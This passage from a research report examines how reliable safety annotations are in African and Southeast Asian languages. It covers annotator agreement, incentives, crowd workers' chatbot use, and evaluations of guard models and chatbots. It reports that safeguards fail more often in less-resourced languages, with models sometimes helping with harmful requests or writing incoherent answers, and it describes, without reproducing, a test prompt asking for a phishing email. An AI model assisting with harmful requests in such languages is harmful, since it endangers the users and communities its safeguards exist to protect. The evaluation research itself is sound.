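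Suppose annotators A and B come from the same region and give identical labels to 100 posts, while C disagrees with them on ten. If C is right about all ten, C is the most accurate of the three, but a manager who judges annotators by agreement would rank C last. Replacing C with another person from A and B's region could raise average pairwise agreement from 93% to 100% without correcting any of the ten labels A and B got wrong.

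Discussion can fix this if C explains the word and the others accept it, but it can also make things worse if C gives in to a friend or someone more senior. The score rises in both cases. Managers can at least keep the labels people chose before the discussion.

Even careful annotators can disagree when a text is ambiguous. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowd workers labelled texts from published studies. They disagreed more on ambiguous texts, as trained coders and AI models do. But their labels matched those of human coders less closely than AI models' labels did, so poor work probably caused some of their disagreement.

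A bonus for matching the majority gives annotators a direct reason to hide what they think. Imagine that C is sure a word is an insult but expects each of the other two to say "neutral" with a probability of 80%. C gets the bonus if at least one of them chooses the same label:

- "insult" wins with a probability of 1 − 0.8² = 36%
- "neutral" wins with a probability of 1 − 0.2² = 96%

C is nearly three times as likely to get the bonus by giving an answer that C believes is wrong.

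However, these rewards can work where most people are right. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarises a Mechanical Turk experiment that compared many kinds of incentive. Workers without any special incentive averaged 2.08 correct answers, and a penalty for disagreeing with others added almost half a correct answer.

The Bayesian Truth Serum added about as much. It is a form of peer prediction, which scores workers against others' answers when nobody knows the true one. Workers give their own answer and estimate how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. If people expect 10% to call a word an insult and 30% do, "insult" scores well even though most people chose "neutral". A minority reading can therefore earn a reward, but only if enough people share it. If only one member of a three-person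 team speaks a southern dialect, a reading specific to that dialect won't be shared widely enough to earn the reward.

Another form of peer prediction scores two annotators by how often their labels match on the same post, minus how often they match on different posts. If both call everything safe, they match 100% of the time on both measures and score zero. If both label perfectly and half the posts are harmful, they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But if only 10% are harmful, their labels match on different posts 82% of the time, and they score just 0.18. The reward for careful work is smallest when harm is rare, as it is in most random samples of posts.

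Annotators who are friends can also cheat this method. If they agree to label a post unsafe whenever it contains a question mark, their labels will vary from post to post and match perfectly without anyone having to read the posts.

### How much a majority vote adds

Majority voting assumes that annotators make different mistakes. If three annotators are each right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right with this probability:

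p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first part is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are.

| Each annotator is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |

When annotators are right 70% of the time, using five per post instead of three costs two thirds more and raises the accuracy of the majority label by about 5 percentage points. Training the three until they are right 80% of the time raises it by 11. The last row covers posts that most annotators misread, such as those with a regional insult, where adding annotators makes the majority label less accurate.

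Majority voting can also override an expert. If one annotator is right 95% of the time and the other two are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 88.9% of the time. The expert's labels alone would be more accurate, but the project may not know which annotator is the expert.

The gains in the first three rows shrink when annotators make the same errors. Suppose each of three annotators is still right 80% of the time, but on some posts they all give the same answer because they rely on the same source, such as a misleading guideline or a colleague they all trust.

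| Posts on which all three rely on the same source | Majority is right | Pairs of annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 68% |
| Half | 84.8% | 84% |
| All | 80.0% | 100% |

In the last row, the project pays for three labels, but the result is only as accurate as a single label. Agreement rises as accuracy falls, so someone who judged the dataset by its agreement score would choose the least accurate version.

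### Annotators who use AI tools

A chatbot can be this kind of shared source. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and used a classifier to estimate how many summaries came from AI. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task on Prolific. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) gave workers on both platforms a survey about drones and looked mainly for signs of copying and pasting.

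The latest figures come from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the tasks submitted by 408 Prolific workers with the workers' ChatGPT histories. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly.

| Study | Period | Platform | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | 33–46% of 46 summaries |
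| Veselovsky and colleagues | July 2023 | Prolific | 33–35% of 168 summaries |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | 84% of 49 people |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific | 8% of 50 people |
| Sehgal and colleagues | December 2022–February 2026 | Prolific | 1% of 712,930 submissions |

The studies covered different tasks. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, while the Prolific submissions came from more than 127,000 studies of all kinds. About 68% of the 408 workers had used ChatGPT on a submission at least once, but the top 5% accounted for 64% of the cases. The 1% figure could be too low, because many of the workers also used other chatbots, or too high, because the sample excluded people who rarely used ChatGPT.

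Workers on Prolific risk little by using AI. Sehgal and colleagues found that 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions earned payment, about the same share as other submissions. Workers were paid in all 60 cases where the researchers could confirm that the instructions banned AI and a payment decision had been made. More than half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers, the form most safety labels take. But Prolific's optional AI detector checks only open-ended answers.

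Measures to stop workers from using AI help to some extent. In the 2023 Prolific study, asking workers not to use AI and showing them the text as an image cut estimated use from 28% to 16%. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of workers may still have used AI, and 29% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

AI assistance doesn't always make individual answers worse. The AI-written summaries kept 40% of the important keywords, compared with 31% for human ones, but they resembled one another much more. That similarity is a problem for a project that relies on several independent opinions, even if each answer looks good.

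There is hardly any evidence on less-resourced languages. The workers in the two most recent studies lived in the United States, Britain or Canada. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use. Three respondents said this use was particularly harmful for low-resource languages. Annotators may use chatbots less in languages that chatbots handle badly, or when the chatbot refuses to discuss toxic text. But a few heavy users matter far more in a small team than on a large platform. If two of three annotators copy their labels from the same chatbot, those labels will win every majority vote.

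## How reliable are the labels in less-resourced languages?

Most dataset makers report how often their annotators agreed, because measuring accuracy requires a set of correct answers, which rarely exists. Across four well-documented projects, agreement ranges from an alpha of 0.40 to a perfect 1. Most of that variation comes from what the annotators read and how each team measured agreement, so the scores don't show which team labelled most accurately.

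### How four projects organised the work

For AfriHate, Muhammad and colleagues had 78 annotators label tweets in 15 languages. Three or four people labelled each one, and a language lead checked the quality. Annotators set aside tweets in the wrong language. For Hausa and some other languages, they also marked the words that made them call a tweet hateful or abusive.

*ALTO* had two annotators and one expert per language. The expert settled disagreements in close contact with the lead researcher. After each of the first two batches, the team met to discuss the posts annotators had disagreed on. One dispute was about posts that used female slurs against men. The group decided that such posts are gendered but usually don't count as gender-based violence, since the target isn't a woman or a member of a gender minority. Annotators then relabelled the earlier posts under the new rule, and only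 the latest label counted.

In one part of *SEA-SafeguardBench*, native speakers wrote pairs of safe and harmful prompts about local topics, so each label is what the writer intended. In another, four annotators labelled prompts and answers about things people are not supposed to do in a given country. They disagreed more about these cultural items than about general ones, so the team added a third label, "sensitive", which they also gave to any item without a clear majority. The paper lists only three Filipino annotators, so either someone else helped or some Filipino items had fewer than four labels.

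AfriGuard had three annotators and a coordinator for each language. Azime and colleagues gave the annotators safety training, extra time and optional breaks. Each coordinator reviewed the annotators' trial tasks before they started.

| Project | Annotators per language | What they labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriHate | 3–11 and a lead | Real tweets | Randolph's kappa 0.46–0.81 |
| *ALTO* | 2 and an expert | Real posts, many of them hard to classify | Alpha 0.40–0.66 |
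| *SEA-SafeguardBench* | 3–15 students | Prompts and answers about local taboos | High for "safe" and "harmful", lower for "sensitive" |
| AfriGuard | 3 and a coordinator | AI-written prompts, safe or unsafe | Alpha 0.95–1.00, average 0.985 |

### Why the scores can't be ranked

Three of the four projects covered Swahili, which makes it possible to compare their scores within one language.

| Project | Question about each Swahili item | Agreement |
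|---|---|---|
| AfriHate | Is it hateful, abusive or neutral? | 0.55 |
| *ALTO* | Is it about women or other gender groups? | 0.55 |
| *ALTO* | What broad type of abuse is it, if any? | 0.47 |
| *ALTO* | What narrower type is it? | 0.62 |
| AfriGuard | Is it safe or unsafe? | 0.99 |
| AfriGuard | Which of ten risk categories fits best? | 0.99 |

Swahili-speaking annotators agreed moderately with each other when labeling real posts and almost perfectly when labeling AI-written prompts. Different people labeled each set, but the material is a more likely reason for the gap than the annotators' skill. An AI model was instructed to write two safe and two unsafe prompts for each AfriGuard scenario. One unsafe Swahili prompt, about refugee aid, asks for a phishing email in the name of the United Nations refugee agency, which hardly anyone would call safe. Real posts can be harder to judge because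 they contain jokes, quotations and insults between friends.

How a project selects its posts also affects agreement. The *ALTO* team used a model to select posts that were hard for it to classify, and many were probably hard for people too. In eight AfriHate languages, by contrast, annotators first picked out tweets that looked hateful or abusive. The average kappa is 0.73 in those eight languages and 0.58 in the other seven. Muhammad and colleagues think this preselection helps explain the high agreement in Hausa and Zulu.

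However, seven of the eight preselected languages had three annotators each, while the languages without preselection had four to 11. Small teams may agree more because the same few people label everything and get used to one another's judgments. *Beyond Majority Voting* reports that agreement tends to fall as teams grow, and cites Somali, Tigrinya, Oromo and Amharic from AfriHate as examples. But among these four, agreement rises with team size, from 0.36 for seven Somali annotators to 0.60 for 11 Amharic ones. None of the four had preselection, so the effects of team size and preselection are hard to separate.

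Preselection also affected the final labels. The first reader's choice counted as a fourth vote, alongside those of the three annotators who later labelled the tweet. If the first readers came from the same team of three, they voted twice on every tweet they had picked.

The choice of statistic can even reverse the order of two languages. On the measure that Muhammad and colleagues used, Twi scores 0.75 and Amharic 0.63. *Beyond Majority Voting* rescored the data with Cohen's kappa, which takes into account how often annotators used each label, and got 0.48 for Twi and 0.60 for Amharic. About 84% of the Twi tweets are abusive, 11% hateful and 5% neutral. Randolph's kappa assumes that guessing annotators would match 33% of the time. With these frequencies they would match about 72% of the time:

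0.84² + 0.11² + 0.05² = 0.72

Much of the agreement on Twi could therefore come from annotators choosing "abusive" nearly every time. *ALTO* compares its alphas with AfriHate's kappas and finds them broadly consistent, but the two measures account for chance agreement differently. The alpha of 0.66 for whether African French posts are gendered would be about 0.75 on AfriHate's measure if the annotators' individual labels were about as lopsided as the final ones.

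English labels aren't always more consistent. *Beyond Majority Voting* also includes an English hate speech dataset from the social network Gab. All the annotators agreed on 75% of its posts, but its kappa is only 0.28, lower than for any of the 12 AfriHate languages in the same comparison. Only about 9% of the Gab posts are hateful, which makes a high kappa hard to reach. *ALTO* cites a study by Lee and colleagues of how people from different cultures label English hate speech, in which alpha was between 0.34 and 0.46. A moderate score in Swahili or Somali is therefore weak evidence that annotators in those languages are worse than English ones.

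AfriGuard's agreement scores were also calculated after a review. When a language had low agreement, Azime and colleagues told the annotators and asked them to recheck all their labels, without saying which were disputed. This is better than pointing out the disputed prompts, which would make it easy to give in to the majority. But the paper reports only one set of scores, so readers can't see how much annotators agreed before the review or which languages went through it. *ALTO*'s scores also reflect some relabelling, though mainly of the first two batches, which made up less than a fifth of the posts.

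### Why high agreement isn't accuracy

AfriGuard's annotator agreement on whether prompts are safe or unsafe is 1.000 in Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Each of these languages has about 2,000 prompts, so three annotators made about 6,000 choices per language. One wrong click per thousand choices would have produced about six disagreements in each language, but the published scores allow at most one. Either the annotators were extraordinarily careful or the review removed their mistakes. The final labels may well be excellent, but the scores don't measure how well three people agree when they work independently.

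The Wolof annotators also agreed on the risk category of every prompt, although the ten categories overlap. A phishing email, for example, is a crime, but it is also deceptive, and deception belongs under ethical and moral risk.

Yet Wolof did worst at an earlier stage, when annotators judged whether the scenarios behind the prompts were plausible. They rated about 85% of the Wolof scenarios plausible, compared with about 99% or more for every other language, even though a score of three out of five was enough to pass. Across all languages, some of the disputed scenarios involved English-centric ideas or events that most speakers had never heard of. The researchers then searched for evidence and found Facebook posts and articles about such cases. Native speakers can evidently doubt something that really happened, and three annotators who share a gap in their knowledge will agree with one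 another.

Differences in rank can also make annotators agree. *Think Outside the Data* notes that during the conflict in Tigray, moderators from dominant ethnic groups influenced the labels for ethnic hate speech. Minority moderators often ranked lowest and had little influence on policy. If they had stopped objecting, agreement would have gone up. A low agreement score in a language whose speakers are politically divided may partly mean that annotators felt free to disagree.

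A team can also make its data look more reliable by leaving out disputed items. *ALTO* collected labels for 3,022 posts but used only 2,117 in its experiments. It kept posts on which annotators had agreed, had differed only slightly or had accepted the expert's decision, which left 88% of the French posts but only 61% of the Arabic and Swahili ones. This is reasonable for testing a classifier, and the team released the full dataset, but the posts it kept are probably easier than those a moderator would see.

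Accuracy is harder to measure than agreement, but a small check would not cost much. A project could have people from several regions label a random sample without seeing the original labels, then discuss the items on which the two sets differ. If 20 of 200 sampled labels were wrong, the error rate for the whole dataset would be about 10%, give or take 4 percentage points. At a minute per label, each person would need less than three and a half hours to label the sample. The hard part is finding suitable people in a language with few annotators.

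### How local knowledge changes a label

Muhammad and colleagues collected Hausa tweets using keywords that could be abusive, but most of the tweets were neutral because such words mean different things in different regions. For example, *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. This is partly why they had people preselect tweets before labelling. But Hausa speakers live mostly in the north, so the people choosing the tweets may have been more familiar with *aboki* as "friend" and missed some of its uses as an insult.

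A team with annotators from both regions would agree less often than a team from only one, but its data would show that the word has two meanings. A project with the budget for three annotators could still hire from both regions, but a majority vote would then depend on which region supplied two of them.

Some posts look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the local context. One Zulu tweet in AfriHate warns people with dark skin who like foreigners' films to stay away from eThekwini, the municipality that includes Durban. The tweet uses a derogatory South African word for African migrants, whom mobs in Durban have attacked in the past. Annotators marked it as hate based on ethnicity.

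In the interviews in *Think Outside the Data*, a Tamil researcher said that people in India use "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear a burka. The researcher also said that gig workers, who are usually men, would rate a comment like "you are my sweetheart" as harmless, while women who have been harassed recognise it as part of a pattern. Another interviewee, a founder who works on Swahili, described a word that means "I could not recognise you" in one region and "to neglect someone" in others. Native speakers of the same language can therefore disagree because of their region, gender or experience, and more training won't necessarily resolve this.

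Meanings also change over time. During the violence around Kenya's 2007 election, people used *madoadoa*, or "spots", to stir up hatred. In 2022 they used phrases from a popular song instead, according to a Tanzanian professor. A classifier trained only on labels made after the 2007 election could have missed the new phrases, even if every label was correct.

In African French, *go facile* is slang for a promiscuous woman, and women sometimes use it about themselves. In one post in *ALTO*, a woman says a man made the mistake of taking her for one. The annotators considered the post gendered but not abusive. The French posts may not all have come from Africa, because a keyword search also finds posts from elsewhere. The labels still reflect how West African women read the posts, whoever wrote them.

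Taboos are even harder to label, because people in the same country disagree about what is acceptable. The Thai annotators for *SEA-SafeguardBench* disagreed about criticism of the royal family. Insulting the family can have legal consequences. According to the paper, criticising it isn't illegal, but some Thais find it inappropriate. The project's rule made such criticism difficult to label, because it counted anything that conflicts with a country's traditions as harmful.

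About 52% of the prompts in this part of the dataset ended up as "sensitive", but the share varied widely.

| Language | Safe | Sensitive | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Burmese | 28% | 68% | 4% |
| Malay | 19% | 60% | 21% |
| Indonesian | 35% | 48% | 16% |
| Vietnamese | 35% | 44% | 20% |
| Filipino | 22% | 39% | 40% |
| Thai | 27% | 37% | 35% |

Filipino has ten times as many harmful prompts as Burmese. The gap could reflect more serious taboos in the Philippines, the different list of topics used for each country, or the small number of people who worked on the project (three Filipino and six Burmese speakers). To separate these effects, annotators from one country would also have to label translated prompts from another. Even then, their labels would show what outsiders think of a taboo, not whether it matters to the people who live with it.

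Most guard models need a yes or no, so a developer has to decide whether to count "sensitive" items as safe or harmful. *SEA-SafeguardBench* counts sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive answers as harmful, because a chatbot can still answer a delicate question carefully. The "correct" label for half the prompts in this part of the test therefore depends on the researchers' decision, and a developer with different standards could reasonably decide otherwise.

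### What people in the field report

For *Think Outside the Data*, Farhana Shahid, Mona Elswah and Aditya Vashistha interviewed 22 people who build language tools or harmful-content detectors, mainly for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. Fifteen were native speakers of one of these languages. Twelve were academics or students, and four worked on safety at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. The interviewees know how companies use labels, but they spoke as AI experts rather than as moderators, so their views on moderators' work are mostly second-hand.

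The clearest reported link between how the work is organised and wrong labels is that some moderators are assigned posts they can't understand. One industry employee said their company had given Kenyan moderators posts in Swahili dialects they didn't know. The company tried to match posts with people who knew the language, but its software was poor at identifying less-resourced languages. A moderator in that position can guess, skip the post or ask a colleague, and a tired moderator with a target to meet will probably guess. Higher pay might help the company hire people who know the dialect, but it wouldn't help the current moderators understand it.

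Staffing can cause the same problem. A participant who had worked at a social media company said one company, whose name the researchers removed, had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010. Two people are unlikely to know the politics and slang of every Arab country. The participant added that much had changed since then but the basic problems remained.

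Academic researchers talked more about money. Without steady funding, they found it hard to keep community experts involved, train annotators and check quality. A small budget could plausibly lead to wrong labels this way, since an untrained annotator is more likely to misread the guidelines. But in the study's Quechua project, a lack of money led to less labelled data, and not obviously to worse labels. The project relied on volunteers, and the researcher in charge said it couldn't rush people who were helping out of generosity. The team labelled only a subset of its data, and even that took months.

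Elswah also wrote the Center for Democracy and Technology's reports on the moderation of Kiswahili (Swahili) and Maghrebi Arabic content. *Think Outside the Data* cites the Kiswahili report for the claims that companies conceal the nature of the work when they recruit moderators and treat them as disposable. It cites the Arabic report on the removal of legitimate posts and the hidden suppression of Arabic posts about Palestine. These citations don't show that poor treatment of moderators causes wrong decisions. Software also makes many removal decisions, and a moderator who correctly follows a bad rule will still remove a legitimate post.

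The interviews show how mistakes can happen but not how often, because they contain no error rates and the researchers chose participants through their networks. A company could check how often it assigns moderators posts in dialects they don't understand by asking them to flag every such post, with no penalty for doing so.

### Do poor working conditions cause wrong labels?

Annotators who are tired, badly paid or insecure in their jobs may plausibly make more mistakes, and the incentive experiments on English-language tasks suggest that pay can matter when extra effort improves the answer. But none of the four projects gave some annotators better pay, less exposure to harmful material or more job security than others and then compared their errors. The interviews don't test this either.

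Comparing these projects can't show whether better pay and conditions make labels more reliable. AfriGuard gave annotators extra time and breaks, paid them more than the local average daily wage, and had nearly perfect agreement, but its prompts were also the easiest. *ALTO* gave annotators trauma training before they started and had an expert for each language, but its agreement was much lower. Within AfriHate, agreement varied from 0.46 to 0.81, although everyone was paid more than the minimum wage. Muhammad and colleagues don't give the pay rates for each language, so differences in pay could explain some of the variation, but so could differences in the posts, team size and preselection.

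Even within one company, other differences between moderators could make working conditions seem to cause errors when they don't. The worst-paid moderators may also get the least training. Those who handle the most disturbing posts may also see more ambiguous ones, so they could be more distressed and make more errors without the distress causing the errors. A company that neglects a language may pay that language's moderators badly, write vague rules for them and assign them the wrong dialects. If it fixed only the pay, the labels might not improve.

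If higher pay does improve labels, it might do so by making the same annotators more careful or by attracting people who know the dialect better. A project that raises pay for its existing team can measure only the first effect. To measure the second, it would have to advertise similar jobs at different rates and compare the people it hires, which is difficult in a language where few people apply.

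A randomised trial could separate these explanations, but the small teams are a problem. Suppose annotators on short shifts label 85% of posts correctly and those on long shifts 80%. If every label were independent, a trial would need about 900 labels per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But one annotator's labels aren't independent, because some people are simply better at the work. The usual correction multiplies the number of labels by:

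1 + (labels per person − 1) × ρ

Here ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from differences between annotators. If ρ is 0.05 and each annotator labels 300 posts, the trial needs about 16 times as many labels, which means 48 annotators per group. AfriHate had 78 annotators across 15 languages, and at most 11 in any one language.

A better design for a small team is to have each annotator work short shifts in some weeks and long shifts in others, in random order, so that lasting differences in skill cancel out. Several language teams could run the same trial and combine their results. The researchers would also need reference labels from people outside the teams, ideally from more than one region. Otherwise they might count a correct southern reading of *aboki* as an error.

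This design suits shift length, breaks and time per post. It works less well for exposure, because distress from one week can last into the next, and hardly at all for job security, because a vendor can't switch it on and off every few weeks. It would also be unethical to assign people to worse conditions than they already have. A vendor could instead introduce longer contracts or lower exposure limits to one team at a time, in random order, and compare the teams that have them with those still waiting.

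Researchers may be able to find some evidence on fatigue without running a trial. Muhammad and colleagues published each annotator's labels, and annotation software can record when someone made each choice. With both, researchers could check whether annotators make more mistakes late in a shift, but the annotators would need to see the posts in random order. In *ALTO*, a model chose the later batches partly because they were hard to classify, so its annotators might seem to get worse over time even if they never got tired.

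## How much do gaps in the data weaken AI safeguards?

Safeguards fail more often in less-resourced languages than in English, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the model. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which chatbots were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in less-resourced languages, even when users meant no harm. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated that study's test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap had shrunk to one percentage point or less. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 configurations of closed models (those not released for download) did worse in English than in less-resourced languages.

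The less-resourced languages in *ROK-FORTRESS* were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which all have tens of millions of speakers. A model that handles them well may still perform poorly in Wolof or Twi.

### Guard models in ten African languages

Guard models do much worse than the leading chatbots. Azime and colleagues had a range of AI models sort AfriGuard's prompts into safe and unsafe, in ten African languages and in English. Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1 out of 100 or lower in the African languages. The score is a weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for safe and unsafe prompts, weighted by how common each type is. Since about half the prompts are unsafe, random guessing would score about 50.

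Meta's Llama Guard models and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the other guard models more often flagged harmless ones. A larger model didn't necessarily do better. The 9-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma scored 53.1, higher than the version three times its size.

Most models scored higher on the English versions of the same prompts. The gap was often widest for models that were good at spotting harm, partly because models that were close to guessing in both languages scored about the same in each. Closed models generally did well in the African languages too, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in them than in English. The best open model, AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, is a general-purpose model with extra training on African-language text. It scored 90.6, easily beating guard models built specifically to detect harm.

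Every model had difficulty naming the type of harm. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 averaged an F1 of only 54 across the ten risk categories in African languages, and no guard model averaged more than 33. Language explains only part of this, since one of the better models, Sunflower Qwen3.5 27B, scored 55 in African languages and 58 in English. The labels may also be confusing, because AfriGuard assigns a risk category even to lawful questions.

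### Weak safety training or weak language skills?

A chatbot can fail to help with a harmful request because it recognises the harm and refuses, or because it can't write a coherent answer. Azime and colleagues call incoherent failures "incidental non-assistance", and found them often in African languages. An evaluator who counted every unhelpful answer as a refusal would overestimate how safe the model is. The protection from incoherent answers could disappear as the model's language skills improve, unless it also learns to refuse.

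To tell these outcomes apart, the team had another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, give each answer two separate scores from 0 to 100, one for how it handles risk and one for its language quality.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
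| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.6 | 70.0 | 39.7 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

A model with a low safety score may have helped with harmful requests, but it may also have refused harmless ones or written nonsense, because the judge gave no credit for safety that resulted only from a bad answer. This rule partly ties the safety score to the language quality score, but the link is still strong. Across all ten models in the full comparison, the two scores have a correlation of 0.94 in African languages.

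The judge comes from the same company as the top-scoring model, which could have biased the scores in that model's favour. Human reviewers agreed with 87% to 96% of the judge's labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, but the team didn't repeat this check in the other seven languages.

AfriqueQwen3.5 4B and Qwen3.5 4B allow a more direct comparison, because AfriqueQwen is a version of Qwen adapted for African languages. The adapted model scored 14.6 points higher on safety in those languages and 8 points lower in English. The adaptation probably taught it more about the languages than about safety, so better language skills alone may make a model safer. However, the two models may also differ in how they learned to follow instructions.

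Language skills aren't enough, though. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B was excellent at classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, but scored only 55.1 for its own answers. A model can apparently identify a harmful request and still respond badly to it.

Lemofouet and colleagues attribute weak safeguards mainly to pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of ordinary text. They conclude that safety methods bring only marginal gains in languages that were scarce in that text. Some of the methods they review need little or no safety data in the target language because they transfer what the model learned in another language. These methods work best if the model already represents the two languages in similar ways. If Lemofouet and colleagues are right, paying annotators for more safety labels will help less in Wolof, which has very little web text, than in Swahili.

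### What happens when researchers add data?

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from experiments that train a given model on more data. Azime and colleagues did this with two small open models. In the plain version of the training, the models learned from prompts paired with good answers. In the structured version, they also learned to write a safety label and a risk category before each answer.

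| Model | Training | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Earth | None added | 50.3 | 78.4 | 28.1 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | Plain | 68.7 | 84.4 | 15.7 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | Structured | 66.4 | 84.5 | 18.1 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | None added | 50.5 | 70.5 | 20.0 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | Plain | 73.9 | 83.0 | 9.1 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | Structured | 38.5 | 65.0 | 26.5 |

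Plain training raised safety in African languages by 18 to 23 points and roughly halved the gap with English. Tiny Aya Earth's F1 score for classifying prompts in African languages also rose from 75.5 to 86.8.

The models seem to have learned something about safety from the new examples, beyond how to write better Yoruba or Zulu. Their language quality improved about as much in English as in the African languages, so the language gap stayed at about 38 points for Tiny Aya Earth and 28 for AfriqueQwen, yet the safety gap shrank. A stronger test would train a third copy on the same amount of harmless African-language text.

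More data didn't always help. Structured training made AfriqueQwen less safe in both languages and lowered its language quality score in African languages from 39.4 to 19.1. Even plain training lowered AfriqueQwen's cultural understanding score in African languages from 58.2 to 47.8.

These gains may also be smaller with real users. The AI model Grok 3 drafted both the training and test prompts. The test scenarios were new, but their style was probably similar to that of the training prompts, without the slang and spelling mistakes of ordinary messages. Only about 9,600 of the 46,306 training examples were AfriGuard's prompts in African languages. Much of the rest was in English, so the experiment doesn't show how much the annotators' work contributed on its own.

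*ALTO* tested whether added training data improves abuse detection in real posts. In its Swahili test, the best existing model detected about 94 of the 241 posts containing gender-based abuse (39%), with about 30 false alarms and an F1 of 0.52. A smaller model trained on *ALTO*'s posts and some older data detected about 188 (78%), with about 125 false alarms and an F1 of 0.68.

The trained Swahili models still missed a lot, and some of what they missed was serious.

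| Type of Swahili post | Posts | Best existing model's errors | Swahili-only model's errors | Three-language model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing private details, or threatening to | 13 | 62% | 46% | 31% |
| Treating women as objects | 20 | 65% | 45% | 40% |
| Insults | 120 | 56% | 20% | 15% |
| Subtle hostility | 21 | 62% | 14% | 0% |
| Harmless posts about women or gender | 89 | 19% | 66% | 75% |

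The first four rows show how much abuse each model missed, and the last shows how many harmless posts it flagged. Some rows contain very few posts, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the rise in false alarms is clearer. A platform that removed posts automatically with either trained model would take down posts from many people who were only talking about women.

The problem gets worse when abuse is rare. On a sample with three abusive Swahili posts among 140, the Swahili-only model found two of them and raised 15 false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 posts were abusive, which is more than the random samples described earlier suggest. If the model found 78% of the abuse and had the same false-alarm rate, it would catch 78 abusive posts and flag about 10,900 harmless ones. Moderators would have to check about 140 flagged posts to find each abusive one.

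### Does the number of examples explain performance?

AfriHate's results from early 2025 are old by the standards of AI, but they let us compare many languages at once. Muhammad and colleagues trained one classifier on all 15 languages and scored it on each. They also trained a separate classifier for each language, but the published scores by class for the Igbo and Swahili classifiers are identical. This may be a mistake, so the table uses only the shared classifier. The table also leaves out the two Arabic varieties because the paper's counts for them are inconsistent.

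| Language | Hateful tweets in the dataset | F1 for hate (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 147 | 79.6 |
| Yoruba | 150 | 11.8 |
| Xhosa | 210 | 72.0 |
| Igbo | 251 | 91.2 |
| Hausa | 343 | 72.8 |
| Somali | 388 | 32.9 |
| Twi | 443 | 60.2 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 1,177 | 49.1 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1,268 | 78.9 |
| Amharic | 2,246 | 78.2 |
| Oromo | 2,293 | 80.1 |
| Tigrinya | 2,940 | 85.0 |
| Swahili | 3,974 | 88.3 |

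Zulu and Yoruba have almost the same number of hateful tweets, yet their scores are 68 points apart. Somali has more than twice as many as either and still scores poorly. But every language with more than 1,200 hateful tweets scored at least 78. Having many examples may therefore prevent very poor results, but scores vary widely among languages with few. The counts include tweets that the team set aside for testing, and the scores come from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

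The classifier scored 84.0 on abusive Yoruba tweets and 82.4 on neutral ones, so it could evidently process the language. It did poorly on hateful tweets in particular. Abusive Yoruba tweets outnumber hateful ones by about 18 to 1, so it had far more examples of abuse to learn from.

The variety of hate in each language may matter too. Ethnicity accounts for about 95% of the hate-target labels in Zulu, compared with 41% in Yoruba, where politics, religion and other targets are also common. A classifier can learn one kind of hate from a few recurring slurs more easily than five kinds. Zulu may also have benefited from the Xhosa tweets in the shared training data, since the two languages are closely related.

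GPT-4o scored 53.0 on Yoruba hate speech with only 20 labelled examples in its prompt, far better than the trained classifier. What a model learned beforehand can therefore partly make up for missing labels. On Zulu, however, the classifier did better than GPT-4o, which scored 67.8.

*ALTO* also shows no simple relationship between the amount of training data and performance. Its three-language model scored 0.75 in Arabic (467 training posts), 0.67 in Swahili (508) and 0.70 in French (718). The quality of the examples can matter more than their number. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

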